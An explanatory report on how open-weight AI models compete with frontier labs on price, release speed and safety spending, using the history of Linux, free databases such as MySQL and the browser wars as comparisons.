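# Open-weight AI models, frontier labs and the lessons of open-source software for safety races

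## What are open-weight models, and how do they compete with frontier labs?

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, mostly sell access to closed models. In late 2026, the term mainly refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open-weight models are now a few months behind these labs' models and often cost much less to use. This competition affects what frontier labs can charge, and it may also affect how soon they release new models and how much they spend on making them safe.

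Free programs such as the Linux operating system and the Firefox browser challenged commercial products in a similar way. Advocates of open AI draw this parallel themselves. In his introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, technology chief of the organisation behind Firefox, writes that "the same play is running again, one layer up."

### Training, inference and token prices

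A language model consists mainly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Developers set these numbers through training, a long computation over very large amounts of text, which they pay for before they earn anything from the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about eleven times as large.

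Inference cost is the cost of running the finished model, mostly chips and electricity, and it recurs with every request. Providers recover it by charging per million tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. They charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). To stay in business, a lab has to set prices that cover inference and, over time, pay back the training, while a seller that never paid for the training only has to cover inference.

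### Open weights and open source

Open-source software comes with the source code its programmers wrote, which others can read, change and use to rebuild the program. Nobody wrote a model's weights, and reading them explains very little about why the model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, draws this contrast between weights and the Linux kernel in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

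The Initiative therefore wrote a separate definition for AI. It requires developers to release the parameters, the code used to prepare the training data and train the model, and all the training data they may legally share. They must describe the rest of the data in detail. The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Most open-weight releases fail because they leave out the training code and data, according to the Initiative. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires. When volunteers tested older models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit groups, passed, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Some developers also restrict what users may do with the weights, and these licence terms can keep a release from meeting the definition.

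Some critics find even this definition too weak. Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold any of it "makes no sense." The Initiative answers that requiring developers to release all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and rule out, for example, models trained on medical records.

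The dispute matters less for competition than it might seem, because a company can sell access to somebody else's model without the training data, as long as it has the weights and permission to use them commercially. The missing pieces matter more for modifying a model or building its successor. Users can run an open-weight model and train it further, but Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, stresses that they cannot customise it as freely as a program whose source they hold. A better successor still requires a company willing to pay for another large training run.

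### How a release creates competition

Moonshot, for example, was the only seller of Kimi K3.1 Pro for about twelve days before it released the model's weights. It began selling the model on October 23, 2026 through its own apps and its API, the channel through which other software sends requests to a model. The Kimi launch announcement promised the full weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that Moonshot then published them on Hugging Face, a public repository for models.

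After that, any firm with enough suitable chips and the right to do so could download the model and offer it. Independent hosts such as Fireworks and Together already served earlier models from Moonshot and other Chinese developers. Hosts of the same weights sell nearly the same product and have no training costs to recover, so they compete on price, speed and reliability, and the price tends to fall towards the cost of inference. This does not happen with closed models. The price-comparison page *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices, $8 and $40, for all four sellers, which are Anthropic and the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

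Customers also need to be able to switch suppliers. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can sometimes switch by changing a web address and a model name. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model this way on its launch day. Switching is harder for a bank that has spent months testing one model in its back office. Usage has shifted heavily toward open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek took first place in weekly requests there on August 3, after Google had held it for 51 weeks, and that eight of the ten most-used models that month had open weights. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch, and its traffic is a poor guide to which models large firms with direct contracts use.

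The last option is for customers to run the model themselves. Amazon (2026), which released its first open-weight language model, Ergo, on December 1, says customers want control over their hardware and the freedom to adapt a model with their own data. That control is expensive. The smallest version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes doubts about how easily companies will be able to run it at first, since Amazon tuned it for its own chips. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and high infrastructure costs were the most common complaint. Even so, being able to leave a provider strengthens a customer's bargaining position.

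An open-weight model can take business from a frontier lab without being as good as the lab's own models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* points out that most corporate work, such as summarising documents or answering customers, does not need the smartest model available. Mozilla's Krikorian told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, though he is hardly neutral, since Mozilla campaigns for open technology.

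### How far behind are they?

Researchers usually compare open-weight and closed models by capability lag, which is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability. They take an open-weight model's score on an index and find the first closed model that scored as high. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time.

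The newest figures fall in the same range. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew because the best open-weight score did not improve in that time. The strongest American open-weight model on this measure, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag varies considerably by task, however. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured a longer lag in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In Amazon's comparisons, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.2 by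 77.9 to 75.2 on the coding test DeepSWE, but scored 13.1 against 72.6 on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks.

Trends depend just as much on the choice of test. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that open models' lag would vanish on that date. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, he found an average lag of just under five months that had barely changed. Four months is a fair working estimate for general ability, but the lag is longer on the hardest and most specialised work.

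### Developers and prices in late 2026

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025 with its R1 model, but hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, dates the real change to the summer of 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do many of the coding jobs that had earned Anthropic its revenue. Alibaba publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models and sells others only as a service. Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, has also done both. Its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the frontier in 2024, but its current Muse Spark Open trails the leading Chinese models on most of the tests Amazon ran.

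Open-weight models vary widely in price, and some closed models cost the same or less. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) calculated that a million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $12 on Kimi K3.1 Pro but $0.75 on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash outside peak hours. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Luna for less than either (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026), and its mid-range GPT-6.2 Sol has the same rates as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

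| Model (developer) | Type | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | One million of each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | 8.00 | 40.00 | 48.00 | Franzen |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 8.00 | 40.00 | 48.00 | Newsroom America |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.00 | 20.00 | 24.00 | Willison |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 2.00 | 10.00 | 12.00 | Newsroom America |
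| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open-weight | 2.00 | 10.00 | 12.00 | Willison |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Open-weight | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | TrustList |
| V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | Open-weight | – | – | 0.75 off-peak, 1.50 peak | Huxiu |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Franzen |

*List prices from the developers' own services, September to December 2026.*

Token prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of a job, because some models use far more tokens than others to finish it. Ergo's output tokens cost less than a third as much as Kimi's, but in Amazon's own software-engineering test the average task cost only about 10% less on Ergo ($1.41) than on Kimi ($1.58).

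### Prices, release speed and safety spending

Competition from open-weight models could change three aspects of frontier labs' behavior, and there are reasons to think each could move in either direction.

Open-weight models may push frontier labs' prices down because customers can switch to them. But a lab that loses its most price-conscious customers may keep its top prices high if the rest will pay a premium for the hardest work. It is also hard to tell which rival a lab is responding to. Anthropic cut the price of its Fable line by 20% on November 9, five days after Moonshot published Kimi's weights, but the new price also undercut OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 20%, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*. OpenAI matched the new price eight days later. Labs may also cut prices because inference costs have fallen, which is the reason OpenAI gave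 for its cuts in September.

Release speed is how soon and how often a lab puts new models on sale, not how fast it develops them. A frontier lab's incentive to release quickly depends largely on what sets the pace of open-weight developers. Suppose an open-weight developer will reach a certain level on a fixed date, four months after a frontier lab could first sell a model that good. For every month the lab waits, it loses one of the four months in which it could sell the model without an open-weight equal, so it has good reason to hurry. If the open-weight developer instead needs to learn from the lab's model, for instance by training on its outputs (distillation), the four months begin only when the lab releases it. The lab then loses much less of its lead by waiting, and might even prefer to keep its best model for internal research.

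Safety spending includes the money, staff and computing power used to make a model less dangerous, as well as the sales lost to delay. A lab that holds back a finished model for two months of testing gives up two months of sales, even if the testers' salaries are small. Thin profit margins make this harder to afford, and a lab may tell itself that caution achieves little if a similar model will soon be free to download. But users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so a closed lab can offer control over misuse that an open-weight developer largely cannot. A lab under price pressure might invest in safeguards for that reason. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November release combined lower prices for Astra with stricter safeguards against cyberattacks, which the company said might interfere with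 some legitimate security research. One release can't show whether total safety spending is rising or falling, but this one shows that a lab can cut prices without weakening safeguards.

Open-weight developers face the same choice with higher stakes, because they cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cybersecurity material from part of the training, and the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to the Korean-language summary *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). Moonshot thus gave up some of the model's ability for the sake of safety. Yet *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model still scored 95% on an independent security test, compared with 58% for its predecessor.

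## What did Linux and free databases do to the prices of Windows, Unix and Oracle?

Linux, released by Linus Torvalds in 1991, is a free operating system, the basic software on which a computer's other programs run. Over the next two decades it replaced most commercial versions of Unix, an older family of operating systems, on servers, but it took very little share from Windows on desktop computers. The free databases MySQL and PostgreSQL spread through websites and smaller companies, while Oracle kept the large customers who brought in most of its database revenue. Bova and Melko (2025) note in *The Economics of an Open-Source Quantum Computer* that economists commonly find that an open-source entrant pushes incumbents' prices down and often changes the quality of their products. In these markets, however, the price cuts went mainly to customers who had a realistic free alternative.

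### Unix lost its servers

In the 1990s Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard each sold their own version of Unix, mostly on expensive servers built around the company's own processors. Linux followed Unix's design closely, so programmers could usually move a Unix program to it with modest changes, and administrators already knew most of the commands. It also ran on cheap servers with Intel-type chips, so customers who switched saved on hardware as well as software.

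According to the market-research firm IDC, Unix servers' share of the world's server revenue fell from about a third in 2005 to about 14% at the end of 2013, while Linux servers' share rose from about a tenth to more than a quarter. Revenue understates Linux use, since many companies installed it themselves on cheap machines. But Windows servers also overtook Unix in 2005, so cheap Intel hardware would probably have hurt Unix even without Linux.

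In 2005 Sun stopped charging for licences to Solaris, its version of Unix, and began publishing the source code. This did little to save the company, which earned most of its money from servers, and in April 2009 it agreed to sell itself to Oracle for about $7.4 billion. IBM, by contrast, had promised in 2000 to spend $1 billion on Linux the following year, because it could still sell servers and services to Linux users.

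### Windows kept the desktop

Throughout the 2000s, Windows ran on more than 90% of desktop and laptop computers, and Linux on about 1%. Few popular desktop programs ran on Linux. *United States v. Microsoft*, Economides's critique of the American antitrust case, explains that Windows's advantage sustains itself because more users attract more programs, which attract more users. Economists call this a network effect, and it tends to give the largest seller most of the market.

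Microsoft nevertheless cut its price for buyers who might leave. In 2003 Munich was considering Linux for 14,000 PCs. Linux Today's *Linux Took on Microsoft, and Won Big in Munich* quotes a USA Today investigation, based on internal documents, which found that Microsoft first asked for $36.6 million to upgrade the city to new versions of Windows and Office. After its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, visited the mayor, Microsoft lowered the price to $31.9 million and then, the day before the vote, to $23.7 million, 35% below the first offer. The council still chose a $35.7 million proposal from IBM and the Linux distributor SuSE, according to Blue Sky on Mars' *In depth look at Microsoft's loss in Munich* (2003).

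Accounts of the negotiations differ slightly. A German newspaper report in Linux Today's *Battle Heats up Munich Software Deal* put an earlier cut at 15% and the number of computers at 16,000. The bids also covered Office, so the 35% discount was not for Windows alone. Microsoft was cutting Office prices more widely at the time. eWeek's *Microsoft Fights On, Loses Munich* reports cuts of 15% in the retail price of Office XP and up to 30% on related programs. Munich was willing to pay 50% more than Microsoft's final price in order to leave. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows.

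Microsoft had more success with netbooks, which were small, cheap laptops. Asus launched the first popular one, the Eee PC, with Linux in October 2007. Windows Vista was too demanding for netbooks, so in April 2008 Microsoft extended the life of Windows XP on them, having been about to retire it. The Wall Street Journal reported a year later that Microsoft was earning less than $15 per netbook after rebates, compared with $50 to $60 for Vista on an ordinary PC. To get the cheap licence, manufacturers had to limit the screen, memory and disk, so more expensive laptops didn't qualify. Windows' share of American netbook sales rose from under 10% in early 2008 to 96% in February 2009, according to sales data that Microsoft published.

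### Why a free rival need not win

*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models the competition between Windows and Linux mathematically. The duopoly is "mixed" because Windows is priced to maximise profit while Linux is always free. In each period, new customers arrive and each chooses one of the two systems. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users report faults and other companies write programs for it. Linux gains more from each user, since its users can also repair the code.

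Windows' lead is y = yW − s·yL, where yW and yL are the two installed bases. The number s, which is greater than 1, measures how much more Linux gains from a user than Windows does. Old users gradually stop mattering, at a rate δ. Let D be the extra amount that the keenest customer would pay to have Windows instead of Linux, which grows with the lead. The other customers' extra amounts are spread evenly between D and zero. At a price p, Windows therefore sells to a share q = 1 − p/D of the new customers, and the lead changes at the rate

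q − s(1 − q) − δy.

Suppose D is $100, s is 3 and the lead is zero. The most profitable price today is $50, which attracts half the customers and earns $25 per arrival. But Linux gets the other half, each of whom counts three times, so Windows's lead changes by 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. At $10, Windows attracts 90% of customers and earns $9 per arrival, but its lead grows by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A seller that cared only about today's profit would charge $50 and eventually lose the market. Microsoft survives in the model by giving up some profit now to protect its position later.

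Even if Microsoft gave Windows away forever and every customer took it, its lead could never exceed 1/δ, which is five periods' worth of customers when δ is 0.2. Windows can survive if it is the more valuable system at that maximum lead. If it isn't, because the benefit of past users fades too fast, Microsoft has to leave the market whatever it charges. This condition does not depend on s, so Linux cannot drive Windows out merely by learning faster. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat use this result to argue against the open-source movement's belief that a large crowd of contributors will eventually beat a company.

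Microsoft may not profit much from surviving, though. Once the lead stabilizes, the equations give a Windows price of D(1 − δy)/(1 + s), which approaches zero as s rises. The basic model has no development costs, and Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat acknowledge that a fixed cost in every period would make Microsoft more likely to leave the market. Frontier labs face such a cost in their training runs.

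Customers who refuse to buy Windows at any price can push Microsoft out if there are enough of them, or if Linux improves fast enough from their use. Governments could play this role. Among 22 countries, Linux sold better relative to Windows in the ten where public bodies promoted open-source software, though the sample is small and those countries may have differed in other ways. Piracy helps Windows, because people who copy it illegally still add to its installed base. In data from 45 countries, Linux did worse where piracy was more common, but the relationship was statistically weak (p = 0.09).

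Competition from Linux has an ambiguous effect on welfare, meaning the total benefit to customers and sellers. It lowers the price of Windows and gives people who won't pay for Windows a free system. But it also divides users and outside programmers between two systems, which makes Windows less valuable to those who stay. If this loss is large enough, a Windows monopoly produces more total benefit than competition does. Government support for Linux can also reduce welfare if it keeps an inferior system in use.

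Economides argued that potential competition was already holding down the price of Windows. Windows made up a small part of the cost of a PC, so a higher price would have put off few buyers. Suppose the hardware costs $1,000 and a 1% rise in the total price of a PC reduces sales by 2%. A seller that faced no potential competition would make the most profit by charging $1,000 for the operating system. PC makers paid Microsoft only around $50. Economides's explanation was that a much higher price would have attracted competitors.

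But the price of Windows could have been low for other reasons. In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, even a monopolist charges less than the price that would maximize its current profit, because gaining more users now lets it charge more later. A low Windows price also helped Microsoft sell Office. The Munich and netbook discounts are therefore better evidence of competitive pressure than the general price of Windows, because Microsoft offered them to particular buyers soon after Linux became an option for those buyers.

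### How far MySQL constrained Oracle

Companies rarely change the database under a program that already works, because they would have to convert the data, rewrite the definitions that organise it, rebuild their backup software and retrain their staff. Free databases therefore grew mainly through new uses, especially websites.

The best evidence on prices comes from the European Commission's investigation of Oracle's purchase of Sun. Sun had bought MySQL in 2008, so the deal would give the most popular free database to the largest seller of commercial ones. *Case No COMP/M.5529* (2010), the Commission's decision approving the purchase, includes revenue shares and a survey of developers and IT managers, which give very different pictures of the market.

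| Database | Share of world revenue, 2008 | Respondents naming it among their most-used databases, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 43.5–48.9% | 25.7% |
| IBM | 21.7–21.9% | 7.3% |
| Microsoft SQL Server | 16.6–19.5% | 48.3% |
| MySQL | 0.2–0.4% | 45.6% |
| PostgreSQL | – | 12.5% |

*Figures from the European Commission. The survey covered Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and respondents could name several databases.*

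MySQL's revenue share was tiny because most people used it for free. Those who wanted support paid between $599 and $4,999 per server per year. Oracle's list prices ran from $5,800 to $47,500 per processor for a permanent licence, although large customers got substantial discounts. One technical report estimated that over three years, including service, Oracle cost slightly less than MySQL for a small user, but MySQL cost less than 5% as much as Oracle for a medium-sized user and about a quarter as much for a large one.

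Oracle, Microsoft and IBM responded at the low end of the market by releasing free "Express" editions of their databases between late 2005 and early 2006. These editions limited the processors or memory a customer could use, and Oracle's and Microsoft's also limited data to four gigabytes. Customers who outgrew the free editions still had to pay. The European Commission thought these editions could be an attempt to stop MySQL from winning over developers and new users. MySQL can't be the whole explanation, since Microsoft had already been giving away an earlier cut-down version of SQL Server.

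Oracle also gave discounts to individual customers. Its sales staff had to justify unusually large ones by email to headquarters, and the European Commission searched these emails from January 2008 to May 2009. Of the documents that named at least one of five rival databases, 20–30% mentioned MySQL, compared with 40–50% for IBM's DB2 and 30–40% for SQL Server. (The public version of the decision gives only ranges.) MySQL was mentioned for between 200 and 400 customers, usually as a reason for the discount. Some salespeople wanted to win even small contracts so that MySQL would not gain a foothold.

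Oracle pointed instead to its general sales records, where MySQL appeared as a competitor in fewer than 5% of cases. Both sources are biased. The emails requesting large discounts over-represent sales with fierce competition, and salespeople had a reason to exaggerate that competition. The general records miss customers who downloaded MySQL without speaking to Oracle, and more than half of the cases list no competitor. The emails are good evidence that MySQL lowered some prices, but they can't show how much it lowered Oracle's average price.

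MySQL remained a poor substitute for high-end databases such as Oracle's. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, planned to use MySQL for one new system but had no plans to replace any existing database, and it regarded MySQL and Oracle as largely complementary. Oracle forecast an operating profit of about 46% of revenue for 2009, so free databases had not yet done much damage to its business as a whole.

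Oracle also benefited from buying a company that its rival MySQL depended on. SAP, which sells business software to large companies, had been working with MySQL since 2003 to make the database suitable for SAP's programs. They had completed ten of twelve planned steps by October 2005, when Oracle announced that it was buying Innobase, which made a key part of MySQL. SAP then abandoned the project. Oracle said this was because MySQL was technically unsuitable, but the European Commission thought the purchase was the more likely reason.

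Experts disagreed about Oracle's merger with Sun too. The Department of Justice said it was unlikely to harm competition (*Antitrust Division Issues Statement on the European Commission's Decision*), but Etro (2009), in *When a merger softens competition*, saw a substantial threat to competition and innovation in business databases. The European Commission approved the merger without formal conditions in January 2010. By then, Oracle had publicly promised to keep improving the free version of MySQL for at least five years. Most of the customers the Commission asked also expected PostgreSQL to replace MySQL if Oracle neglected MySQL.

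PostgreSQL grew, and it has been the most widely used database in Stack Overflow's annual developer survey since 2023. Oracle's share of revenue eventually fell, to about a fifth of the wider database market in 2021, according to the research firm Gartner. By then Microsoft and Amazon were ahead of it, and part of Amazon's revenue came from running MySQL and PostgreSQL for customers.

### What separated displacement from coexistence

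These markets differed most clearly in how easily customers could switch. Linux could run most Unix programs after modest changes, but it could not run most Windows programs, and moving a large company off Oracle was a major project. For AI, the equivalent test is how much work a customer has to redo and recheck after replacing a closed model with an open-weight one.

The free product also had to be good enough for the customers who paid the most. Linux eventually handled nearly everything companies had done on Unix servers. MySQL did not become good enough for the most demanding databases, so Oracle could lose websites and small firms without losing most of its revenue. Similarly, how much income frontier labs lose to open-weight models depends largely on how much of it comes from work those models still do badly.

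Microsoft and Oracle could also offer low prices to some customers without cutting them for everyone, through netbook licences, free editions and private discounts. Selling an extra copy cost them almost nothing. Sun made its software free but still had expensive hardware to sell. Similarly, a frontier lab can sell a cheap model alongside an expensive one, as long as the expensive one still brings in enough to pay for training.

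These conditions overlapped, and a handful of markets is too few to tell how much each one mattered. It also matters who pays to improve the free product. IBM and many other companies supported Linux, but a database that depended on a single company was more vulnerable.

### Why free databases became less free

MySQL's owner made money from a licence called the GPL. Anyone could use the program for free, but a company that sold a product containing MySQL had to publish that product's source code or buy a commercial licence. Cloud companies had to do neither, because they run the database on their own machines and rent out access instead of distributing copies. Amazon was already offering MySQL this way in 2009, and the European Commission noted that Sun, which then owned MySQL, earned nothing from it. The Commission also questioned whether Amazon could keep the service going without Sun's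 free updates.

Newer database companies had the same problem and changed their licences. MongoDB, Elastic and Redis all complained that cloud providers were profiting from their software without contributing enough in return. In October 2018, MongoDB introduced the Server Side Public License, which requires a company that offers the database as a service to publish the source code of the whole service, including its management and backup software. Few cloud companies would accept that, so in practice they have to negotiate a paid licence or stop using new versions. The Open Source Initiative does not accept the licence as open source. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, dropped its permissive licence in 2021, and Redis, whose database keeps data in memory for speed, did the same in 2024.

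The new licence terms applied only to new versions, and anyone could continue from the old code. Amazon used the last open version of Elasticsearch to start a competing project, OpenSearch. Within days of the Redis change, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed a similar continuation called Valkey. The cloud companies had enough engineers to do this work themselves and enough customers to pay for it. Elastic and Redis have since restored an open-source licence as an option.

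If the companies hosting an open-weight model take most of the revenue from it, the developer could respond the same way, by restricting its next model or keeping it closed. The hosts would then have only the old model to sell, unless they trained a successor themselves.

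## What did the browser wars do to the speed of releases?

Web browsers are better evidence on release speed than on price, because from early 1998 both leading browsers were free. Their makers could no longer win users with discounts, so they competed on features, on quality and on getting their browser onto new computers. Major releases came quickly in the mid-1990s, almost stopped after Microsoft won the market, and sped up again after Firefox and Chrome arrived. Rivalry explains only part of this, since updating software over the internet also became much easier.

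### Netscape against Microsoft

Netscape released version 1.0 of its browser, Navigator, in December 1994 and soon led the market. Microsoft followed in August 1995 with Internet Explorer, which was clearly worse. Microsoft then released three more major versions in 25 months, and its browser team grew from about six people to about 100 by version 3. By late 1997, reviewers preferred Internet Explorer as often as Navigator. Netscape released new versions at a similar pace, and Microsoft later quoted a judge's finding that Internet Explorer's rapid improvement gave Netscape a reason to improve Navigator.

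Microsoft never charged separately for Internet Explorer, while Netscape depended on browser sales. Their share of Netscape's revenue fell from about 45% in the last quarter of 1996 to 13% a year later, according to a company announcement reproduced in Baker's *Anyone remember this?* (2008). In that announcement, on January 22, 1998, Netscape made its browser free and promised to publish the source code of the next version. CNNfn's *Netscape frees up browser* (1998) put the browser's market share at around 60% by then. Netscape hoped that a free browser would bring customers to its server software and website.

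Microsoft had a different business to protect, its Windows operating system. Economides explains that the American government saw Navigator as a threat to Windows because it worked on many operating systems and programs could be written to run on top of it. The trial judge agreed that this threat was why Microsoft gave its browser away. Microsoft was spending about $100 million a year to develop Internet Explorer, and it offered to cover what some internet providers owed Netscape for browser licences.

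The free challenger in this first contest was therefore proprietary, and the incumbent, Netscape, turned to open source. This did not speed up Netscape's releases. It published the code on March 31, 1998, but the developers found the code hard to work with and decided that autumn to start again. Netscape never finished version 5. Version 6, which crashed often, came out in November 2000, 41 months after version 4.

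### The long gap after Internet Explorer 6

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 and version 7 in October 2006. An update in August 2004 added a pop-up blocker and fixed security problems, but web developers waited five years for a major new version.

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that had taken over Netscape's open-source project, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. Microsoft had said in 2003 that new versions of Internet Explorer would come only with new versions of Windows. It reacted to Firefox in February 2005 by reversing this policy and announcing Internet Explorer 7 for existing Windows XP users, while Internet Explorer still had about 89% of the market.

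| Browser and versions | Period | Main competition | Average gap between major releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape 1–4 | 1994–1997 | Internet Explorer from 1995 | 10 months |
| Internet Explorer 1–4 | 1995–1997 | Netscape | 8 months |
| Netscape 4–6 | 1997–2000 | Internet Explorer | 41 months |
| Internet Explorer 4–6 | 1997–2001 | Netscape, in decline | 24 months |
| Internet Explorer 6–7 | 2001–2006 | Little before Firefox in 2004 | 62 months |
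| Internet Explorer 7–11 | 2006–2013 | Firefox, then Chrome as well | 21 months |
| Firefox 1–4 | 2004–2011 | Internet Explorer, then Chrome as well | 13 months |
| Firefox 4–9 | 2011 | Chrome and Internet Explorer | 8 weeks |

*Averages calculated from release dates. They count Firefox 1.5, 3.5 and 3.6 as major releases, but not Internet Explorer 5.5.*

### Chrome's fixed schedule

Google launched Chrome in 2008 and was soon releasing a new version about every three months. In July 2010 it announced a cycle of about six weeks. Google's *Release Early, Release Often* (2010) compares the new schedule to trains that leave on time. Engineers with an unfinished feature had previously had to rush it, delay the whole release or wait three months for the next one. Now they could hold the feature for the next release, six weeks later.

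Mozilla adopted the same approach after releasing Firefox 4 in March 2011. Firefox 5 followed after 13 weeks and Firefox 6 after another eight, and from then on a new version came out every six weeks. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), write that Mozilla sped up its releases partly to compete with Chrome, which was taking its users. Firefox moved to a four-week cycle by early 2020, and Chrome did the same in 2021.

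Firefox and Chrome both halved their release cycles again in September 2026, to two weeks. Firefox 155 began the new schedule on September 1, and Chrome 153 followed a week later. According to Sneddon (2026), in *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September*, Mozilla regards its change as an experiment and may adjust it.

### Who paid for the challengers

Neither Mozilla nor Google had to earn money by selling its browser. Netscape had employed most of the programmers on the Mozilla project, and after Firefox's launch Mozilla got most of its income from search engines that paid to be the browser's default. Google supplied about 85% of Mozilla's revenue of $67 million in 2006. It kept paying after it launched Chrome, because searches from Firefox users still brought it advertising income.

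Chrome served the same business more directly. Google publishes most of Chrome's code as the open-source project Chromium and pays the engineers from its advertising income. The open challengers could therefore release often for years without charging users, as Microsoft had done with money from Windows. A volunteer project without such a sponsor would have struggled to keep up, so the browser wars are mainly evidence about competition between well-funded organisations.

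### Did rivalry cause the faster releases?

The averages suggest that competition sped up releases, but the individual gaps are less convincing. The gaps between Internet Explorer versions grew every time from 1995 to 2001, from 3 months to 9, 13, 18 and 29, so Microsoft was already slowing down while Netscape still led the market. Early versions were simple, and adding to the larger, later ones without breaking them probably took longer.

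Delays to Windows are a second explanation for the five-year gap. Internet Explorer 6 came with Windows XP and version 7 with its successor, Vista, which Microsoft finished years late. Microsoft's change of plan in 2005 is good evidence that Firefox mattered. But Internet Explorer 7 came out only weeks before businesses could buy Vista, so Firefox may have done more to get the new browser to XP users than to speed up its release. The later gaps fit the rivalry explanation better. Microsoft took 29 months to release version 8, then 24, 18 and 13 months for the next three versions, while competing with both Firefox and Chrome.

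Automatic updates contributed at least as much as competition to the very short release cycles. In the 1990s people got a new browser from a disc or a slow download and had to install it themselves, so a release every six weeks would have reached few of them. Chrome updated itself in the background. The web was also growing quickly, which made new features and security fixes more urgent whether or not a rival had them.

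The companies' explanations are consistent with both views. Google's 2010 announcement did not mention competitors. Chrome was already releasing faster than its major rivals, as Internet News' *Google Ramping Up Chrome Releases* (2010) noted, so Google was not trying to catch up. In 2011 Johnathan Nightingale, then director of Firefox engineering, wrote that Mozilla was speeding up its releases because the web was "under threat" from "walled gardens", meaning closed platforms where a company controls what developers can offer. This is also rivalry, but with app platforms rather than other browsers. Public announcements are weak evidence of motive, since companies seldom admit that a competitor forced them to act.

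The 2026 change is the hardest to attribute to rivalry, because Chrome had just under 69% of desktop use when Google announced it, according to heise online's *Google shortens Chrome browser release cycle from four to two weeks*. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, give security as a main reason. AI tools and outside researchers are finding more bugs, and Google publishes fixes in Chromium's code before most users receive them. Attackers can study a fix to work out the flaw and exploit it in browsers that have not yet updated. More frequent releases shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

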